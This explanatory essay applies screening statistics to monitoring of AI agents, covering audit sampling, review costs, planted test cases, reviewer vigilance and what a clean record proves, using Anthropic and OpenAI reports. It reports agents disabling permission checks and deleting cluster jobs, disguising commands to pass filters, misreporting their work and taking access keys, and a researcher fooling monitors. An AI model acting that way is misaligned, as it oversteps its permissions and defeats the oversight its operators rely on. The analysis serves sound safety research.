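The same calculation gives a feasible audit for breast screening, because cancer is thousands of times more common in a hospital's scans than harm is in the invented company's actions. In the earlier example, a miss rate of 10% meant one cancer in 750 cleared scans. A hospital could show that the rate was no higher by auditing 2,250 cleared scans and finding no cancer. At five minutes each, that would take about 190 hours. In practice the hospital would need to audit more scans, to allow for a few misses.

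### Sampling by score

If misses are more common among cleared cases that scored just below the threshold, a team can learn more by auditing those cases more heavily. It can still estimate the total number of misses if it knows each case's chance of selection and corrects for it with inverse-probability weights. For example, a miss that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 misses, because on average the team finds only one in every 1,000 like it.

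The table applies this to the invented monitor and the 100 weekly audits. Each band's share of the audits is proportional to the square root of the product of its cleared actions and its expected misses, which gives the most precise estimate of the total number of misses.

| Score of cleared action | Actions a week | Expected share of misses | Audits if random | Audits by score | One miss found counts as |
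|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3.12 | 21,850 | 71% | 2 | 25 | 874 |
| 1 to 2 | 135,900 | 25% | 14 | 37 | 3,673 |
| Below 1 | 841,300 | 4% | 84 | 38 | 22,140 |

Suppose the auditors find four misses in a year, three in the top band and one in the middle. The estimate for the year is 3 × 874 + 3,673, or 6,295 misses, which is about 121 a week.

With this plan, the team is about nine times as likely to read any given missed action as it would be with random audits. Its estimate of the total is as precise as one from four times as many random audits. Narrower bands could raise that factor of four to nearly six, but no higher. The team could find more misses by putting all 100 audits in the top band, but that would only lower its threshold for suspicious cases, and it would learn nothing about the other 977,000 cleared actions.

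Using real scores to allocate audits may save much less. The mammograms of Bernstein and colleagues can be divided in the same way. Of the 49 cancers that the software cleared at the 0.05 threshold, 3 were in the lowest-scoring band, 28 in the middle band and 18 in the band just below the threshold. The best allocation across these bands would save a hospital only about a tenth of its audits, because the middle band held more than half of both the cleared scans and the cleared cancers.

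A more serious problem is that the plan uses the monitor's scores to decide where to look for the monitor's mistakes. The 4% in the bottom band comes from assuming that the scores of harmful actions follow a normal curve. But a monitor may misinterpret what an agent is doing and give a dangerous action a score near zero. If all the misses are like that, sampling by score is worse than sampling at random, because reviewers would read 38 actions a week from the bottom band instead of 84.

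When the auditors find no misses for a year, the upper bound on misses depends heavily on how they are distributed across scores. If misses follow the normal curve, sampling by score gives a bound of about 65 a week, compared with 580 from random audits. If they could all lie in the bottom band, sampling by score gives a bound of about 1,280 a week. The team can't choose between 65 and 1,280 without knowing whether low scores are reliable, and it ran the audit partly to find that out.

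The estimate is also unstable when the auditors do find something. In the example with four misses, a fifth in the bottom band would add 22,140 to the year's total and raise the weekly estimate from 121 to 547. That fifth miss would be the most important one the team has found, even if it looked like a fluke, because it would show that the monitor can be confidently wrong.

A sensible compromise is to choose half of the audits by score and half at random. The worst-case bound is then about 790 misses a week, and the team still reads many more borderline cases than it would with random sampling alone. Every kind of cleared action needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a kind that never appears in the sample.

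### How much people read at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about its human review than most developers. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, confirms that people read about 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic gave the same figure in an April risk update on its model Mythos Preview, and also reported that one part of the pipeline flagged about 30 summaries a week for a researcher. Even if each transcript took an hour to read, reading 50 a week would be little more than one full-time job.

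Anthropic's most-used platform may produce 50 to 100 million transcripts in a week. If people read only the 50 that the invented monitor scored highest, they would see just 3% or 4% of the harmful ones. For them to see 90%, the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts would have to be about six standard deviations apart. This is not an estimate of the miss rate of Anthropic's pipeline, which is more elaborate than one score and one threshold, but it indicates how well the automated stages have to work when people read so few transcripts.

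Most of that work falls to the filters after the first monitor. In April the monitors marked roughly 1% of the internal traffic they read, and Anthropic reported that the next stage discarded 95% of what one of the two monitors had marked. By August, according to thezvi, the second stage was cutting false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the dangerous cases. According to the April update, staff regularly change these filters without measuring how many dangerous cases the new versions discard.

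thezvi argues that such losses are tolerable if they are random and worrying if they follow a pattern. The arithmetic supports him. If a filter keeps each dangerous transcript with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, and an agent misbehaves in the same way ten times, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten gets through. If the filter always discards that kind of misbehaviour, none of them does.

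At least two real misses followed a pattern. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage focuses on the routes to the most serious harm, such as a model sabotaging safety research. That priority is defensible with only 50 places a week, but Anthropic says it would have liked to see these two cases.

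The budget also limits what the monitors read, because running a large model over every transcript is expensive. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor for each type of deployment. The August report gives these shares, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists them.

| Internal traffic | Share that the monitors read |
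|---|---|
| Replies written with visible reasoning, from the most common agent software | all |
| Other replies written with reasoning that show signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

This is like sampling by score, except that the sampling rate depends on the type of traffic. The 25% sample includes part of most coding runs, because most runs contain many actions and the monitor reads the prompt along with each sampled action. In the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of checking a harmful action that happens once. An agent would have to repeat the action about 350 times before the monitor had an even chance of checking it at least once, and about 3,500 times in the traffic sampled at 0.02%. Each harmful action that the monitor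 finds in the 0.2% sample suggests that there are about 500 in that traffic.

ai.rud.is states that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. That would be a striking illustration of the danger, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, which names an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute as the main reason for the higher rating. The table covers Anthropic's internal traffic.

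Another incident in the same post shows more clearly how traffic can have no chance of selection. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company neither logged nor monitored that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

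The company also chooses not to monitor steps in which the agent uses no tools, since these can't do anything directly. thezvi objects that the agent may still plan or try to persuade the user in those steps, and that no zone should ever be completely safe from monitoring. He proposes giving every output a small random chance of inspection, however harmless it looks. His proposal is statistically better, because even a very low inspection rate makes an estimate possible for steps that would otherwise have none. Like the 5,200 audits, though, a low rate would reveal only common problems.

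Anthropic says its researchers spent "tens of hours" reading transcripts by hand to check the models that monitor training and score its behavioural tests. Some of this was reading of the second kind, meant to find what the models had overlooked. The researchers chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't depend on a model's score, and they did not see many important misses. If they spent 50 hours in total, with a third of that on these transcripts at five minutes each, they read 200 of them. Even if those 200 were a random sample with no misses, as many as one cleared transcript in 67 could be harmful. The reading is good evidence against a monitor that routinely overlooks bad behaviour, but it gives little information about rare misses.

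When Anthropic had to search a large archive, people read almost none of it. From May 2025 to April 2026, a misconfigured setting disabled both the bioweapon filters and the logging of warnings on the platforms that its contractors used. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the company later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over all of the roughly 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reports, 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. People read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes.

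That was a reasonable way to look for the worst cases. But the 62 exchanges had all been flagged, so reading them could not show how many dangerous exchanges the model had cleared. Reading 3,000 random cleared exchanges as well would have taken about 250 hours, and even if none of them were dangerous, the model could still have cleared up to 133,000 dangerous ones.

In the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. At five minutes each, human review would have taken about 380 person-years. A more expensive model could also audit a far larger random sample than people could, but it may miss the same kinds of transcripts as the first model.

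### When a review is worth its cost

So far the budget has been a given. A company can also ask how large it should be. A review is worth doing if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs:

review if p × L > c

An action is worth reviewing when pL > c, where p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss that a review would prevent if it is, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a reviewer costs $120 an hour and takes five minutes per action, so c is $10. If reviewing a harmful action would save the company $1 million, the company should review any action with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful.

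To apply this, the team has to turn the monitor's score into a probability. In the invented example, a harmful action is e^(3s − 4.5) times as likely as a harmless one to get a score of s. At the threshold of 3.09, that ratio is about 118. Since only one action in a million is harmful, an action at the threshold has about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being harmful. Reviewers should therefore expect to see nothing but false alarms for weeks.

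The next table gives the number of reviews that the rule calls for at different losses, still for a million actions a week.

| Loss from one harmful action | Review if the probability exceeds | Reviews needed a week | Full-time reviewers | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,200 | 3 | 49% |
| $1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 11,700 | 24 | 77% |
| $10 million | 1 in a million | 66,800 | 139 | 93% |
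| $100 million | 1 in 10 million | 232,000 | 483 | 99% |

If a harmful action costs $1 million, a company that does 1,000 reviews a week should do almost 12 times as many. The extra reviews would cost about $107,000 a week and prevent about $304,000 in losses. A company that stays at 1,000 is acting, perhaps unknowingly, as if a harmful action cost about $85,000, because at that loss, reviewing an action at its threshold would only just be worth the cost.

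The loss in the formula, L, is only the part that a review can prevent. If people read the record a week after an agent has leaked customer data, they may stop a second leak but not the first, so L could be a small fraction of the total damage. L is also lower if reviewers overlook some of the harmful actions they read. Both corrections reduce the number of reviews worth doing, but the company still bears the loss that reviews don't prevent.

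A fixed audit budget is best spent on the actions with the highest expected loss, which may not be the most suspicious ones. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly deleting a $2,000 test dataset has an expected loss of $2. One with a 1 in 50,000 chance of leaking files worth $50 million has an expected loss of $1,000, so a reviewer should read it first even though it is 50 times less likely to be harmful. Anthropic's monitoring rates fit this approach to some extent, since its monitors read 25% of the coding agents' impactful actions and 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use.

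However, the rule takes p from the monitor's score, so it will never select an action that the monitor confidently but wrongly rates as harmless. It also excludes random audits of low-scoring actions. In the example, an action with a score of 0 has about a one in 90 million chance of causing a $1 million loss, so reading it reduces the expected loss by about one cent. Random audits are still useful because finding a harmful action among the low scores would show that the probabilities are wrong, and correcting them would improve later decisions. A company therefore has to set aside some of its budget for random audits before it applies the rule to the rest.

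The bottom rows of the table require more reviewers than a company is likely to have. If a harmful action could cost $10 million, then for every million actions a week the rule requires 139 people who can tell whether an agent is quietly doing something wrong. Some of the traffic described earlier is far larger than a million actions a week. A company can lower the threshold only until its staff can't review any more actions, but it can also reduce the loss an action could cause. It can give the agent read-only access, keep backups so that deletions can be reversed, or keep the agent away from the most sensitive systems.

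In the table, with 1,000 reviews a week and a possible loss of $10 million, the company would miss 54% of the harmful actions and lose an expected $5.4 million a week. Paying for all 66,800 reviews would cost $668,000 a week and leave about the same amount in expected losses, for a total of $1.3 million. If the company instead limited the agent so that its worst action would cost $100,000, the original 1,000 reviews would be nearly enough, and reviews and losses would total about $64,000 a week. Restricting the agent is the better choice unless it costs more than about $1.3 million a week in lost work.

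In August 2026 Anthropic restricted its own training for this kind of reason. It had paused the riskier environments in which its unreleased models practise tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company restarted most of the training after several weeks, with a new classifier in place. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until people could review them by hand.

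## Testing monitors and reviewers with planted cases

A company can plant dangerous transcripts to test its monitor without waiting for its agents to misbehave. It can write these transcripts itself or edit real ones. Catching 299 of 299 planted cases shows a miss rate of at most 1%, but only on cases like those.

Real harmful transcripts may be different. Let w be the share of real dangerous cases that are unlike the planted ones, a the miss rate on familiar cases and b the miss rate on unfamiliar ones. Then

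real miss rate = (1 − w)a + wb

Planting more cases of the same kind improves the estimate of a but gives no information about w or b. If 5% of real cases are unfamiliar and the monitor misses half of those, the real miss rate is at least 2.5%, however many cases the company plants. The next table assumes the monitor misses 1% of familiar cases.

| Share of real cases that are unfamiliar | Monitor misses 10% of them | Misses 50% | Misses all |
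|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 10.8% | 20.8% |

The company can reduce w by planting new kinds of cases, but it can't measure w that way. Measuring w would require a representative sample of real harmful transcripts, and with that sample the company would have little need for planted cases.

Realistic cases are also slow to make, so the most realistic tests tend to be the smallest. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave results for a monitor that watched its coding agents. The upper bounds here are calculated from the report's counts.

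| Planted transcripts | Caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle scenarios, partly written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% of 187 | 13% |
| Simple scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 of 37 | 7.8% |
| Scenarios from other outside researchers | 45 of 46 | 9.9% |
| Real transcripts edited by hand | 5 of 5 | 45% |

The hand-edited transcripts are the closest to real use because staff chose sessions in which an agent had a good opportunity to do harm. But catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of 45%. The larger sets relied on models much weaker than Opus 4.6, the agent that most needed monitoring.

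Planted transcripts can also differ from real ones in simple ways, such as length. In April Anthropic reported that its newer monitor caught 87% of the cases in a hard public benchmark. It caught 63% when 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless material came before the dangerous part, and 32% when another 200,000 came after it. Anthropic considers the last test less like its own setup, where the monitor runs many times during one transcript.

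A higher catch rate may also come from flagging more traffic. Anthropic's newer monitor caught 100% of one set of synthetic dangerous transcripts, up from 92% for the older one, but it flagged 1% of internal traffic instead of 0.3%. For the invented monitor in the discussion of audit budgets, lowering the threshold enough to flag 1% of traffic instead of 0.3% would raise the catch rate from 60% to 75% without making the monitor any better at distinguishing dangerous transcripts from harmless ones.

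### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A scan or blood test usually detects advanced disease more easily than early disease, so its sensitivity depends on the mix of patients in the study. If the study has a larger share of obvious cases than the clinic does, the test will seem more sensitive than it is in practice.

The risk of bias is greatest in enriched studies, where researchers add cancer cases to the set of scans. The bias comes from which cancers they add, not how many. Hospital archives hold far more cancers that radiologists found at screening than cancers they overlooked.

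Take the Norwegian study of a million mammograms, with 70% of scans cleared, and treat the interval cancers, 23.3% of the total, as the unfamiliar cases. The mixture formula then gives the overall miss rate reported earlier:

76.7% × 1.8% + 23.3% × 34.5% = 9.4%

An enriched study that used only screen-detected cancers would have reported 1.8%, and adding another 10,000 such cancers would only have made that figure more precise.

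Installing the software in Norway would not change how tumours look on a scan, so researchers can estimate w from past cancers and expect it to stay roughly the same. But a capable agent that wanted to avoid detection might choose the kind of action that its monitor misses. In that case w could rise towards 100%, and the real miss rate would approach b.

### When an agent can choose how it looks

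A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitors. The newer monitor caught every synthetic dangerous transcript (b near 100%) but about 0% of the attacks that used the best strategy a person had devised (a near zero). Its real miss rate is therefore roughly w, the share of harmful cases that use that strategy. The monitor would miss about one harmful case in 1,000 if agents happened on the strategy that rarely, but it would miss nearly every attack by an agent that knew the strategy and always used it.

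Some evidence suggests that w is still small. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still need to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so their planning would probably leave such notes. METR also found that agents were much weaker at stealth than at engineering. In the Anthropic exercise, model-written attacks did far worse than the best human strategy, even though the model had been told about that strategy in varying detail. The monitor scored 14 out of 15 against the model's attacks.

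Anthropic reports that its models did not mention the known gaps when staff asked them to guess the monitoring system's main weaknesses. The company therefore treats the gaps as a fixed reduction in the catch rate, much as a hospital would treat hard-to-see cancers. This seems reasonable for current models, but the test is weak evidence about the model that matters most, because a model planning to exploit a gap would have a reason not to mention it. The argument also must be rechecked for each more capable model, because w may change from one model to the next.

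Developers can plant an agent instead of a transcript by training a model to misbehave, letting it work and checking whether the monitor detects the misbehaviour. The model produces its own transcripts, which makes the test more realistic and less dependent on the developer's imagination, though the developer still chooses what kind of misbehaviour to train. Anthropic trained one such model to behave badly only under conditions that its pre-release audit was unlikely to create. The audit missed the problem, but the monitors detected the model's harmful behaviour.

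Anthropic also tested for collusion between monitor and agent. It gave Mythos Preview the role of monitor in situations where a disloyal model might protect another copy of itself. Anthropic saw no concerning behaviour, but the samples were small, another Claude model did most of the grading, and Anthropic says the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

### Testing every stage together

To catch a dangerous transcript, the company has to cover it with a monitor, the monitor has to flag it, the later filters have to keep it, and a reviewer has to recognise it. The shares multiply:

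share caught = coverage × monitor's catch rate × share kept by filters × share recognised by reviewers

With coverage of 80% and three later stages at 90% each, the pipeline catches 58% of dangerous cases (80% × 90% × 90% × 90%). A company could truthfully say its monitor catches 90% of dangerous cases while its whole system misses 42%. To catch 90% overall, four equally good stages would each need to succeed on 97.4% of the dangerous cases that reached them.

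Each rate in the formula applies only to the cases that survived the stage before. If a company instead tests each stage separately on the full set of planted cases, it can't simply multiply the results. Suppose each of the three later stages fails on 10% of the planted cases. At 80% coverage, the pipeline catches 72% of dangerous cases if all three fail on the same 10%, but only 56% if each fails on a different 10%. Separate tests that report only a rate for each stage can't distinguish these outcomes. Sending the same planted cases through the whole pipeline measures the overall catch rate directly.

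Coverage in the formula means the share of dangerous cases that a monitor reads, which may differ from the share of traffic it reads. SecurityBrief reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's traffic is outside its monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. If that unmonitored traffic contained 5% of the harmful actions, because people used those setups for unusual work, coverage would be 95%, not 99.9%.

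As of February, Anthropic had used planted cases to test its monitor but not the filter that came next. The monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Those that passed the filter were summarised automatically, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The monitor's 91% catch rate was therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous transcripts a person would see.

GovAI examined what companies publish about this kind of monitoring and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything. Both use planted transcripts, but Anthropic's published results, as noted earlier, stop at the first monitor. OpenAI publishes a comparison with its own staff, in which the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. In the terms of the mixture formula, the comparison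 measures a on the easiest cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well either company's monitoring works, and recommends that companies:

- report the share of model output that they monitor in each type of deployment;
- report the share of planted attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
- report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
- report how long it takes to detect an attack;
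- make planted attacks similar to the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

Multiplying the first three shares gives the pipeline's overall catch rate, provided that harm is as common in the monitored traffic as in the rest. By August 2026 Anthropic was publishing its coverage by type of traffic and some test results for its filters, which partly meets these recommendations. The last recommendation is the hardest to check. An outsider can verify a percentage, but nobody has a collection of real attacks by misaligned models to compare the planted ones with.

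The share that reviewers escalate matters because the other figures cover only the steps before a transcript reaches a person. If the company assumes that its reviewers recognise every case they see, it sets the last factor in the product to 100%. Experiments on people searching for rare things give good reason to doubt that assumption.

### How often people miss rare targets

People miss a target more often when it is rare, even when they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which people searched images in a simulated baggage check. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

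Those searchers were not professionals, and nothing depended on their answers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. They gave 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones fictitious names and records, then added them to a Boston hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. The planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

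| | In ordinary work, about 1% cancers | In the laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal scans wrongly called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible, since all six laboratory readers found the same seven and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Readers may miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand stronger evidence before calling something abnormal, or because they become worse at telling targets from harmless shapes. False alarms fell from 27% to 20%, which suggests the first explanation, though the fall could be chance. But if readers had only demanded stronger evidence, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17% under the normal-curve model used earlier for monitor scores. Misses rose to 30%, which suggests that readers also became worse at telling cancers from normal tissue. An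 earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no such loss, so the question is still open.

The study's estimate of the clinical miss rate is imprecise, because 15 misses in 50 cancers give a two-sided 95% interval of 18% to 45%. The setting also changed along with the prevalence, since one reading took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have favoured the clinic, where the radiologists believed patients depended on them. That is plausible, but radiologists in a busy clinic may also be more hurried and more often interrupted. A cleaner design is hard to imagine, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

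The 30% is also not an estimate of the share of cancers the hospital normally missed, because Evans and colleagues chose cases of varied difficulty, including some cancers that radiologists had already missed once. The normal cases may have been unusually hard too, since the radiologists recalled 20% of them, compared with 7.2% of all women in the Los Angeles study. The comparison between the two settings is more trustworthy than either rate alone because both settings used the same scans.

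This complicates enriched studies that compare software with people. A program with a fixed threshold gives a scan the same result even if the last thousand scans were normal. If radiologists miss 12% of cancers in the laboratory but 30% of the same cancers at work, the laboratory comparison overstates how well they perform in practice.

More recently, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and traced most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. That would make the effect hard to fix by telling people to be careful. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, distributing rewards unequally improved detection of rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

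None of these experiments used transcripts of AI agents. A reviewer of transcripts reads text, often with a summary of why the monitor was suspicious, which may direct attention to the right place. But harmful transcripts could be far rarer in a reviewer's work than cancers were in Boston. In the invented company with 1,000 reviews a week, about one reviewed action in 2,200 was harmful. If reviewers there missed 30% of the dangerous cases that reached them, the four-stage pipeline would catch 45% instead of 58%.

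Anthropic reported in February that its employees' checks on a coding agent's commands seemed weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful one. It suggests that the employees had become less careful because almost none of their checks had found anything malicious.

### Whether planted cases keep reviewers alert

Many countries require airports to plant cases. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag and tells the screener immediately if they spot it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. Airports use the system mainly to train and measure screeners, but planted cases might also help screeners find real weapons by making targets less rare.

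In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted displays with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. In a first experiment with 102 students, 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted displays, with feedback after each, raised the share of real Ts that the students found. Scattering the planted displays among the real ones worked about as well as presenting them in one block, and false alarms stayed rare.

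In a second experiment, with 160 students and two possible targets, T and O, the benefit did not carry over to a target that was never planted. When every planted case contained a T, for example, the students became better at finding Ts but not Os. In a third experiment, planted cases raised the share of targets found from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that people did not inspect more of the display but looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, which may explain why the benefit did not carry over.

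So planted cases can lower a reviewer's value of a without changing b. If a company keeps showing its reviewers the same few kinds of sabotage, they may get better at finding those and no better at finding anything else. Their scores on planted cases would then improve, and the company could wrongly conclude that they were catching more of every kind of harm.

Other experiments are less encouraging, even for familiar targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested double reading, used in Australian breast screening, against a scheme in which one person read each image and spent the time saved on planted cases. The participants, who were not radiologists, searched for letters in the first experiment and for blurred discs that resembled tumours in the second. Targets appeared in 4% of the real images, and planted cases raised the overall rate to 44%. With planted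 cases, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing improvement in their ability to tell images with targets from images without them. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided that they could not recommend one.

That result is less negative for AI monitoring than it sounds. They compared planting cases with using two readers, and planting did about as well as adding the second reader. More false alarms may also be acceptable when each takes an hour to investigate and a miss could cost millions. But a company can get both more catches and more false alarms by telling reviewers to escalate more cases, which costs less than planting cases. Planting would be clearly better only if it made reviewers better at telling real problems from harmless cases, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chen and Howe cite studies of cervical-cancer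 screeners and airport staff in which short bursts of common targets did improve this ability, but the effect wore off after a few dozen cases.

Keeping people alert also takes many more planted cases than measuring their performance does. Becker and colleagues added 20 planted displays for every 100 real ones, and Chen and Howe added about 71 per 100. If a team reads 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's does, about 8 of them would have to be planted at the first rate and about 21 at the second. Evans and colleagues raised prevalence only to 1%, and their radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers.

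Measurement takes much less work. If a company planted one dangerous transcript a week among the 50 its reviewers read, and they caught all of the first 29, it could be 95% confident that they miss at most 10% of such cases. This would take just over half a year and use 2% of the team's reading. The company would have to hide the origin of each planted transcript as carefully as the Boston team did, and stop any alarm from setting off a real emergency response. It should also keep some kinds of planted case out of the reviewers' training and the monitor's development. The miss rate on those cases would give the company one estimate of b.

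## What it means when a monitor finds nothing

A company can't conclude that its agents are safe just because its monitor has run for months without flagging anything that turned out to be dangerous. A monitor that could not recognise the danger would produce the same record.

Call a flagged case a true alarm if people confirm that it is dangerous. A case produces a true alarm only if it is dangerous and the monitoring catches it, so the probability of one is the prevalence p times the sensitivity s. (Sensitivity here means that of the whole pipeline, from coverage to the human reviewer.) With N independent cases, the chance of no true alarm at all is (1 − p × s)^N. This is the clean-record formula behind the rule of three, with p × s in place of the miss rate, so the 95% bound is

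p × s ≤ 3 ÷ N

The record limits the product and neither factor alone. Any prevalence would fit if the sensitivity were low enough. A limit on the prevalence needs a figure for the sensitivity from somewhere else:

p ≤ 3 ÷ (N × s)

The expected number of dangerous cases among the N is N × p, which is therefore at most 3 ÷ s, regardless of N. The table gives both limits for 10 million transcripts without a true alarm.

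| Sensitivity | Highest prevalence compatible with the record | Dangerous transcripts among the 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 in a million | 3 |
| 50% | 0.6 in a million | 6 |
| 10% | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 1% | 30 in a million | 300 |
| 0% | no limit | no limit |

With 100 million transcripts instead of 10 million, the prevalences in the middle column would be ten times lower, but the last column would stay the same. Finding nothing in more transcripts shows that dangerous ones are rarer, but the monitor may still have missed just as many of them.

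An absence of alarms should also make the company more suspicious of its monitor. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the monitor catches 90% of severe transcripts or none of them. Separately, she thinks it equally likely that the agents produced ten severe transcripts or none. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%. A working monitor would almost certainly have caught at least one of ten severe transcripts, so the absence of alarms all but rules out that combination and leaves the other three equally likely. Her probability that there were severe transcripts falls from 50% to about 33%, and her probability that the monitor is useless rises from 50% to about 67%. Another 10 million transcripts without an alarm, from the same agents and monitor, would barely change either probability.

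### OpenAI's record of no severe cases

In March 2026, OpenAI published a record of this kind for the coding agents its employees use. According to Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026), the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting. It read each session in full, including the agent's written reasoning and all tool output, and assigned a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end. In about five months it read tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity and went to people for review. Many of these alerts occurred because staff had deliberately provoked the agents. None reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes misbehaviour such as scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own aims.

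If a monitor catches a tenth of severe cases, finding none in 10 million transcripts, the low end of that range, is still compatible with about 30 severe cases among them. OpenAI has said that it cannot yet confidently estimate how many cases its monitor misses in real traffic, so nobody inside or outside the company can say which row of the table applies.

The 1,000 alerts do show that the monitor can detect some misbehaviour. It found agents that disguised commands to get past a filter, agents that misreported what they had done, and one that took access keys from a computer's password store after its normal login failed. But these agents were taking shortcuts on the task they had been given, and mostly left the evidence in their reasoning. An agent with aims of its own would have more reason to hide them, so the monitor's record on shortcuts is weak evidence of how well it would detect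 such an agent.

The monitor could also have graded a severe transcript too low. If it had graded the transcript as moderate, a person would have read it and could have corrected the grade, but if it had graded it as minor, probably no one would have read it. There may be many transcripts graded as minor, because OpenAI describes three kinds of misbehaviour as "common", meaning that each affects less than 1% of traffic. Less than 1% of 10 million could still be tens of thousands of transcripts, far more than the 1,000 that people reviewed.

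OpenAI's main evidence about the monitor's sensitivity is the comparison with employee reports mentioned earlier. The monitor also found cases that employees had not reported. The strength of a perfect match as evidence depends first on the number of reports. If the monitor catches all n reported cases, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n), which is 55% for 5 reports, 74% for 10 and 90% for 30.

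Such a bound applies to misbehaviour that employees notice and report, which GovAI suspects is the obvious kind. The monitor flagged everything the employees reported but gave none of it the highest severity, so either the employees never reported a severe case or the monitor graded one too low. If they never reported one, comparing its flags with their reports gives no information about the monitor's sensitivity to severe cases, which is the sensitivity used in the bound.

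The comparison can be misleading. Employees found nothing that the monitor had missed, so the overlap method used earlier for the Córdoba trial would estimate that no cases were missed by both, whatever the other counts were. OpenAI doesn't claim that, and acknowledges that subtler misbehaviour could have gone undetected.

OpenAI also tested the monitor on planted cases, in which an agent tried to slip sabotage into proposed changes to the company's code. The monitor caught every attempt, but OpenAI calls the evaluation unrealistically straightforward in many ways. Together, these results are decent evidence that OpenAI's agents were not often doing something severe and easy to recognise, but there could still have been a few dozen well-hidden cases.

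### METR's doubts about the assessment of Opus 4.6

The same problem arises when a company tests a model before release and finds nothing alarming. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 drew on simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use. The company claimed that this assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, meaning stable aims that conflict with what the model's developers want. It separately claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment, and only this second claim concerns the assessment's sensitivity.

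METR, which had access to an unredacted copy, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the assessment had found no such evidence, but rated its agreement with the claim about hiding as "Uncertain". It said its primary disagreement with Anthropic was about the sensitivity of the assessment.

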